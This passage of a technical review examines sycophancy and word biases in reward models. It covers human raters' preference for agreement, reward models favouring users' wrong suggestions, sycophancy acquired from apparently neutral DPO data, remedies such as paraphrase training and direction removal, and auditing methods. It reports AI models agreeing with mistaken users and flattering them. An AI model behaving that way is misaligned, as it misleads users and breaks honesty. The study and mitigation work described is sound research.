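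Under the broadest definition of sycophancy, almost any bias towards pleasing wording counts, and so does a bias towards bold text. A more useful definition requires the answer to agree with or flatter the particular user. By that definition, "Wonderful news!" in a message about a parcel is cheerful but not sycophantic, while "What a wonderful essay!" may be flattery, depending on how good the essay is.

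Agreement and praise also seem to be distinct inside language models. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) and later work found that the two correspond to independent directions in a model's internal activity, according to Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. If so, a model can have one tendency without the other. Similar wording is also poor evidence of a common cause. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed modes of sycophancy that produce very similar text. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activity separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onward.

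### Crossing tone with agreement

A word bias adds reward whatever the user believes, while sycophancy adds reward only when the response matches the user's view. Suppose that a reward model's score is

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w\,g(y) + s\,A(x,y)$$

where $q$ is the quality of the answer, $g$ is 1 for warm wording and 0 for plain wording, and $A$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w$ is a bias about tone, because $g$ depends only on the response. The weight $s$ measures the pull towards sycophancy, because $A$ also depends on what the user wrote.

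The table shows invented scores for two reward models. Both give 2 points for a correct answer, but one adds a point for warm wording and the other adds a point for agreement.

| Answer | Tone bias, user right | Tone bias, user wrong | Agreement bias, user right | Agreement bias, user wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, agrees | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Plain, agrees | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Warm, disagrees | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
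| Plain, disagrees | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

To find $s$, keep the tone fixed and subtract the score for disagreeing from the score for agreeing. Do this once for a user who is right and once for a user who is wrong, then take the average:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_{\text{right}} + d_{\text{wrong}})$$

The points for correctness cancel, much as the effect of answering the question did when we compared "best" with "worst". For the model with the tone bias, the differences are 2 and −2, so $s$ is 0. For the other model, they are 3 and −1, so $s$ is 1.

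The two models' scores match exactly for warm agreement and for plain disagreement, so an experiment that compares only those two kinds of answer can't tell a preference for warmth from a preference for agreement. Both models also score a correct answer highest for the mistaken user, so checking only whether the top-scoring answer is correct would miss both biases.

Real scores may not add up this neatly. Warm wording might raise the score only in answers that agree with the user, and detecting this would require comparing all four kinds of answer. An answer can also agree through its tone. Sharma and colleagues asked five chat assistants for feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. The feedback was more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. Since the text was the same each time, the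 warmth was itself sycophantic.

### How much people reward agreement

People tend to choose answers that agree with the user, though not by a wide margin. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer the raters had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

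No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a weight of 0.24 in the Bradley-Terry formula. The regression accounts for the other features, so it is some evidence that raters reward agreement itself as well as a pleasant manner, provided GPT-4 told the two apart correctly.

Agreement is often the right response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge both how far each answer in three sets of human preferences validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation. The last column of the table excludes ties.

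| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | More agreeable answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's preference data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 58.8% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 58.9% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52.5% |

The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as for valid factual claims. But in the Arena votes, it was also large for invalid claims about morals or relationships. For those claims, voters preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries. So the raters' instructions and backgrounds may matter a great deal. The answers also differed in tone, and some voters may have wanted kindness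 more than agreement.

### Sycophancy in reward models

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, one of the few commercial reward models with published results of this kind. Using 266 misconceptions, they compared its scores for answers that convincingly agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. The sycophantic answer scored higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

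The 95% figure is weak evidence about the effect of agreement alone. People wrote the bare corrections, while the sycophantic answers were the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another Anthropic reward model. Much of the difference probably came from detail and polish. The 45% figure is better evidence because both answers made an argument, but the sycophantic ones still benefited from that selection.

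Stronger optimisation against this reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers sampled up to 32 answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the chosen answers gave in less to users' suggestions and repeated fewer of their mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes both increased. Sycophancy was already present when that training began, so earlier stages probably contributed too. The training did not remove it, as it should have if the reward model had strongly penalised sycophancy.

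Shapira and colleagues explain how the direction can vary. Applied to agreement, the covariance rule means that weak optimisation makes agreement with false beliefs more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. They also trace this condition back to the raters. Let $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ be the probability that a rater prefers an agreeing answer $y_1$ to a correcting answer $y_0$. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly, the condition holds when

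$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right] > 0$$

Optimisation doesn't always make agreement more common, even when agreeing answers usually win. Suppose that raters prefer the agreeing answer with a probability of 60% in nine tenths of the pairs, but only 1% in the rest, where agreement would be dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09 because they are so negative in the dangerous pairs. Weak optimisation therefore makes agreement less common.

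A sycophantic reward model may score "yes" higher when the user believes yes and "no" higher when the user believes no. A fixed preference for certain words can't produce that reversal.

To see how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with three open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, with similar rates across the models. They also found that a policy agreed with mistaken users more often after RLHF than before.

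The invented table illustrates a weakness of this experiment. The researchers produced the agreeing answers by instructing a language model to support the user, which may also have made those answers more encouraging. They acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding to this style, and they didn't control for length or strength of sentiment.

Fein and colleagues come closer to isolating agreement with the user. They added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked which of the possible answers a reward model scored highest. They used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion. The table shows how often each model scored the user's suggested answer highest.

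| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

An ideal model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Warm wording can't easily explain the failures, because the suggestion was in the user's message. These results are the strongest evidence that current open reward models favour agreement itself, although they cover only questions with known answers, not open-ended advice.

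Some of the changes in these results have a cause other than sycophancy. DeBERTa chose the right answer only 60.2% of the time when the user suggested it, down from 100% (by construction) without a suggestion. A preference for agreement would have kept that figure high. The extra text in the prompt must have disturbed the scores in some other way, and it may also have done so when the user suggested a wrong answer. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the user's message would show how large this effect is.

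### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

A model can become more sycophantic even if its preference pairs don't favour agreement. Blank and colleagues studied this in OLMo 3, an open language model with seven billion parameters. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

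In almost half of the DPO pairs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the rejected one. The larger model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo only on these pairs, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the chosen and rejected labels, the rate fell to 0.6%.

The pairs rarely contain disagreements with users. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 involve a user correcting a fact, and the assistant never gives up a correct answer in those 11. A language model graded all the pairs and found agreement in 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen 10.6% of the time.

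Blank and colleagues offer an explanation based on the implicit reward that DPO learns. If one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the log ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to an answer, as in the comparison of Gemma with Llama. If the first model gives in to users more often, the reward also favors giving in, even though no training pair shows it. To test this, the researchers trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers and compared each model's sycophancy with the log ratio of the rates at which its two writers gave in. The ratio explained 76% of the variance in sycophancy.

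Filtering out up to 60,000 pairs that seemed most closely related to the behaviour left it almost unchanged, so the signal appears to be spread across the dataset. The signal can be more concentrated in other preference data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that training on 25,000 pairs, selected from 740,000 to increase sycophancy, did increase it in several models. Earlier work had found that pairs selected this way look unrelated to the behaviour.

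Some of the OLMo result may reflect instruction following rather than sycophancy. Several of the 11 challenges are orders, such as "Correct yourself immediately", and a model that has learned to follow instructions better may comply for that reason. The experiments also use no separate reward model, and the trained models have only seven to eight billion parameters.

Even so, the mechanism applies to words at least as easily as to agreement. If the writer of the chosen answers uses "nuanced" more often than the writer of the rejected ones, the implicit reward favours the word, even if nobody likes or notices it.

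### What the biases have in common

Human approval is the most obvious cause that these biases share with sycophancy. Raters may choose an answer because it contains a compliment, a concession or a cheerful word, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to treat any of these as a sign of quality. Riggs and Brinkmann's early reward model fits this account, since both an exchange of thanks and a concession that the user was right raised its scores.

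The best-known public case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it had made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable. Shapira and colleagues cite an OpenAI account that attributes such a regression to putting too much weight on short-term signs of user preference. These signals could reward praise, agreement and enthusiasm together, so the case supports a common cause but doesn't show how much each contributed.

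If the biases share a cause, training a model to be warm might also make it agree more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite Ibrahim and colleagues, who found in experiments that such training can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy. In their own experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards from a language model that graded answers for values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than after training under instructions that played down the same values.

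That is a small effect, and the researchers had deliberately picked 20 values that seemed likely to make the grader favour sycophantic answers. Values picked at random sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it. Rewarding empathy can therefore also encourage agreement, but it doesn't have to. The grader was a language model following written criteria, which may behave differently from a reward model trained on human choices.

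*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found a more direct link between sycophancy and emotional words. The researchers took multiple-choice questions in which the user had already stated an opinion, and compared a language model's internal activity when it gave the agreeing and the disagreeing answer. This comparison produced a "sycophancy direction", which tone couldn't have influenced because the two answers differed only in a letter, A or B. The researchers then measured how strongly various training datasets activated that direction. The highest-scoring datasets tended to contain positive words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual.

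This suggests that agreement and positive wording overlap somewhat in the three small open models tested. But the high-scoring datasets also tended to involve personas, subjective topics and named individuals, any of which might activate the same direction. Replacing "glad" with a neutral word in the same texts would show whether the wording matters.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The clearest difference from sycophancy is that many word biases don't favour the user's opinions. Reward models built on Llama score "freedom" higher whether or not the user values freedom, and the reward that favoured goblins did so whether or not the user liked them. Rewarding extra spaces between words is even less likely to be a form of flattery.

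Origin is a weaker reason to distinguish these biases from sycophancy. Reward models inherit some of their word preferences from their base models, but sycophancy may also start before training on human feedback. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in three open models with three tests at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score that they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. As with overused words, human feedback could still have contributed indirectly, through fine-tuning examples written by other assistants.

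The evidence on when sycophancy appears during training is inconsistent. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that giving in to a user's objection was largely absent from base models but present in every later checkpoint. Yang and colleagues found high rates of it in all their base models. For the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3, they measured an increase from 60.5% to 63.8% during DPO, while Blank and colleagues measured an increase from 12% to 32%. One test used maths and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the other used a single challenge to a multiple-choice answer. Until researchers understand such differences, they can't use the stage at which a bias appears to decide whether it is sycophancy.

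Attempts to remove these biases give a better reason to distinguish them from sycophancy. Fein and colleagues found that deleting a single direction from a reward model's internal activity reduced its penalty for phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure". The same method couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. A reward model can detect a stock phrase from the response alone, but it has to compare the response with both the user's view and the facts to detect sycophancy.

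## What reduces these biases, and at what cost?

Developers can weaken a known bias in a reward model with little loss of general accuracy, but doing so often lowers the scores of answers that deserved high ones. Most tests concern length, formatting, jargon or phrases of doubt. There is much less evidence about emotional tone, so judging how well these remedies would work on it requires some inference.

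### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

If a reward model overvalues a feature, the obvious remedy is to train it on more pairs in which the answer with that feature loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with the Skywork data. For each feature, such as jargon, they looked for pairs in which neither answer had it, then had GPT-4o rewrite only the rejected answer to add it. They further trained their reward models on a mix of these new pairs and ordinary ones from Arena.

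Across the five features, disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness, by 22.8 percentage points, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreeing with the user. The original models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and agreeing with the user less often than people did, so penalising these features moved the models away from people's preferences. With only 100 test pairs per feature, though, each increase amounts to four or five pairs per model.

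This method can easily overcorrect. In the Skywork data, the answer with jargon wins 544 of every 1,000 pairs that differ in jargon, so jargon has a weight of 0.18. For every 1,000 such pairs, adding 88 in which jargon loses brings the weight to zero, but adding 500 brings it to $\ln(544/956) = -0.56$. Developers therefore need to identify the feature and know how much people like it. For a cheerful tone, Arena's votes suggest that the right weight may be above zero.

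The rejected answer was already worse before GPT-4o rewrote it. A reward model that detects this difference in quality ranks the new pair correctly from the start, so it learns little from the pair and overcorrects less.

### Giving paraphrases the same score

Wu and colleagues tried a remedy that doesn't require anyone to name a feature. They used a dataset in which people had rated each answer, and had a Llama model paraphrase every answer. For an answer $y$ with rating $s$ and paraphrase $\tilde y$, training minimises

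$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The first term keeps the score close to the rating, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of the two versions. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 10. The table compares this method with ordinary training when both are tested on the original RewardBench text and on the altered versions from reWordBench.

| Part of RewardBench | Original text, ordinary training | Original text, paraphrase training | Altered text, ordinary training | Altered text, paraphrase training |
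|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, where the differences between answers are subtle, the drop in accuracy on altered text was roughly half as large for the model trained on paraphrases, at 8.7 points instead of 16.6. But more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original text. The improvement was also almost entirely on alterations other than paraphrasing, such as typing errors and added quotation marks. For paraphrases alone, the drop only went from 6.6 points to 6.4, which is odd given the model's training. On ordinary chat, the drop for paraphrases fell from 5.0 points to 1.4. On safety questions, the new model was less accurate on both original and altered text.

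Wu and colleagues also used the new reward model to pick the best of 64 answers and to choose examples for training a policy. A Llama model rated the results better than those from an ordinary reward model in up to 59% of cases. The same Llama model had written the paraphrases, so human ratings would be more convincing.

The second term of the formula assumes that a change of wording never matters. Suppose people rate a kind reply to a grieving user 4 and would rate a flat paraphrase of it 3. A model that reproduced this one-point gap would incur a penalty of 10, while a model that scored both replies 4 would incur none. If the paraphraser also corrects grammatical errors, the training makes the model less sensitive to them.

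### Removing a direction from the network

Mechanistic reward shaping, the method of Fein and colleagues, corrects a finished reward model without retraining it. To correct the penalty for doubt, the researchers write pairs of answers that differ only in an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". For each answer, they record $h$, the list of numbers in the network's last layer at the final token. They average these lists separately for the hedged and the plain answers, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$, and they then remove the part of $h$ that lies along it:

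$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction, and a value of 1 removes that part completely. If the output layer is linear with weights $v$, the score changes by $-\alpha\,(p^\top h)(v^\top p)$. The correction therefore raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount for each unit of doubt, whatever the prompt.

The pairs come from templates, so making them takes little work. The researchers used about 500 examples from most benchmarks and 1,172 from the largest collection. The correction reduced the average accuracy loss caused by hedging a correct answer from 22.6 points to almost zero.

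The method also reduced bias related to length. One model picked a long-winded correct answer over a wrong one 56.2% of the time before the correction and 75.5% afterwards. Some models also became less sensitive to where the right answer appeared in a list of options. Combining several corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The correction did more damage than that small loss suggests. Before it, when the four newer models could identify the right answer, they correctly scored the plain version above the hedged one in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. After it, they did so in only 56% to 77%.

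Fully removing a bias can also destroy useful information. In another test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and checked whether a model favoured higher confidence on the questions it could answer. For the Llama-based Skywork model, the correlation was 0.35 both before correction and at half strength, but 0.13 at full strength.

The bias towards agreeing with the user was much harder to correct. On exam questions, AllenAI's model followed wrong suggestions 50.0% of the time before the correction and 36.2% afterwards. But when the model was wrong and the user suggested the right answer, it followed the suggestion only 37.2% of the time after the correction, down from 82.6%. Fein and colleagues also doubt that a simple correction can remove preferences for the style of particular language models, because style is too closely tied to content.

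The study didn't include emotional tone. A stock opening such as "Wonderful news!" is similar to a phrase of doubt, so its direction should be fairly easy to find. But whether cheerfulness is appropriate depends on the request, and a fixed penalty doesn't adjust for that.

### Separating wanted from spurious causes

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) corrects for bias before the reward model scores anything. The researchers assume that hidden factors produce each text, some reflecting what people want and others spurious. A separate network compresses each text into two sets of numbers from which it can reconstruct the text. Training keeps the first set statistically independent of a label for the suspected bias, such as whether an answer contains a certain phrase. The reward model then receives only the first set.

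The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the first set can capture everything about the wanted factors and nothing about the spurious ones. The label must have at least two values, the spurious factors must vary enough with it, and the wanted factors must be independent of the label. The last condition is hard to meet. In the earlier example, the enthusiastic answer was the more accurate one in 70% of pairs, so accuracy was not independent of enthusiasm. Accuracy would then count as spurious under the theorem's definition, and the method would discard it too.

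A second theorem requires many raters with varied tastes and a record of who gave which scores, but no label for the bias. Every rater must care about all the wanted factors, and no spurious factor may influence every rater. The method therefore keeps a preference for "nuanced" if every rater slightly likes the word. It also treats warmth as spurious if even one rater is indifferent to it, however much the others want it.

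Ng and colleagues tested only the labelled version on text. In the first test, they added "Yes, you are right." to the training answers so that the phrase usually appeared in preferred ones, then changed this pattern in the test data. Their model's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. In the second test, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size during training. Their model's worst accuracy was 60%, compared with 31% for the ordinary model.

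These tests are closer to lexical bias than most, because the misleading cue is a fixed phrase or a kind of word. But the networks were small and old (BERT and GPT-2), and 63% is not far above guessing.

### Biases that nobody has named

The four remedies differ in what developers must know before they start.

| Remedy | What developers must supply | Does it handle an unnamed bias? |
|---|---|---|
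| Added pairs | A description of the feature and of how much people like it | No |
| Paraphrase training | A good paraphraser | Partly |
| Removing a direction | A few hundred contrasting examples | No |
| Learned representation, labelled version | A label for the bias | No |
| Learned representation, unlabelled version | Identified raters with varied tastes | In theory |

Paraphrase training has the best evidence, since it also helped with alterations that weren't in its training. But it only affects preferences for features that a paraphrase changes. If the paraphraser tends to keep the word "nuanced", a preference for that word can remain.

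Automated searches can supply the descriptions of biases that the other methods need. *RewardExplainer* adds its proposed mechanisms to rejected answers and trains the reward model on the new pairs, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with features they had chosen themselves. *UNMASK* (2026) searches the preference data for telltale features. It found signs of length and formatting biases in RewardBench 2 without being told to look for them. In one part of the benchmark, nine of the ten strongest features were unrelated to particular words. This analysis involved no reward model, so it doesn't show that a model has learned these patterns.

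A benchmark on which the bias causes errors may also be enough to reduce it. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimate how giving more weight to each training pair would change a reward model's errors on RM-Bench, then retrain the model on the reweighted training pairs. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one, and in its easy pairs the reverse is true.

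For a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the Skywork pairs, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard pairs and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy ones. When both answers had the same style, accuracy fell slightly, from 70.6% to 69.1%. The model relied less on style but became no better at judging content. It also became worse at one kind of safety question, which the researchers traced to a small group of training pairs.

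*SteerRM* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to correct a reward model without retraining it. According to figures quoted in *Patterning in Practice*, it gained 10.3 points on the hard pairs and lost 5.5 on the easy ones with a different model. Neither result concerns emotional words. To build a similar benchmark for them, researchers would first have to establish which answers should have a warm tone.

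### When people want the warmth

The main difficulty with all these remedies is that people sometimes want warmth or a vivid word. Suppose half of all requests come from upset users, and raters choose the warmer of two otherwise equal answers to those requests 80% of the time. The other half are factual questions, for which raters have no preference about tone. The right weight on warmth is then $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ for the upset users' requests and 0 for the factual questions.

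If the warmer answer wins 65% of the time overall, a reward model that can learn only one weight for warmth learns a weight of 0.62. That is too high for the factual questions and too low for the upset users. A blanket penalty that brings the weight to zero fixes the error on factual questions but nearly doubles the error for upset users. Vivid words raise the same problem, since "miraculous" may be the best word in a story but a poor one in a medical report.

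Developers could instead ask people to choose between the two versions in counterfactual pairs, for different kinds of request, and train the reward model on their choices. This would cost more than always labeling the warm version as worse, but the reward model could learn when people prefer warmth.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues demonstrate this for length bias in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama assistant against a Skywork reward model and subtracted points for each token. The answers became shorter, but the assistant also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. The rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy did not occur without the length penalty, so the penalty must have caused them.

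The covariance rule suggests how this can happen. If $k$ is the confidence of an answer, $\ell$ its length and $c$ the charge per token, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(k,\, r - c\,\ell) = \operatorname{Cov}(k, r) - c\,\operatorname{Cov}(k, \ell)$$

If confident answers tend to be shorter, perhaps because expressing doubt takes extra words, a length penalty makes them more common even if the reward model doesn't favour confidence. Similarly, if answers with fewer exclamation marks tend to use enthusiastic adjectives more often, a penalty on exclamation marks could make those adjectives more common.

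Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a remedy removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or overcorrected it. To distinguish these outcomes, developers also have to examine answers from a policy optimised against the corrected reward. None of the 30 published remedies the researchers reviewed came with the necessary evidence.

### An order for auditing

Developers can start checking for these biases by training reward models from several base models on the same preference pairs and comparing how they score the same words and answers. Three of the models that Fein and colleagues tested share a training method but have different base models. On multiple-choice maths questions, the Llama-based model's accuracy differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the right answer came first or last. For the two Qwen-based models, the differences were 7.5 and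 4.4 points. A gap like this between models suggests where to look more closely, but the comparison will miss any bias that the base models share.

The next step is to test the suspicious features with counterfactual pairs of whole answers. These tests should also cover emotional tone and grammatical errors, even if the base models agree about them. People should judge at least a sample of the pairs, including some for requests where warmth is welcome and some for requests where it isn't.

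Developers should count words in the policy's answers during training and compare each saved copy with the starting policy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking length, confidence and sycophancy in at least two policies. Adding word counts takes little extra work, and might have helped OpenAI notice the mentions of goblins before it had to filter them out of its training data.

Detecting a change in how often a model uses a rare word takes a lot of text. A word that appears ten times per million words will appear about 30 times in 10,000 answers of 300 words each. If it appears 60 times in a later sample of the same size, the increase is about three standard errors, but among 20,000 words of similar frequency, roughly 15 would increase that much by chance. A second sample would rule out most of these. For any word that still stands out, developers can go back to counterfactual pairs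 to check whether the word itself raises the reward model's score.
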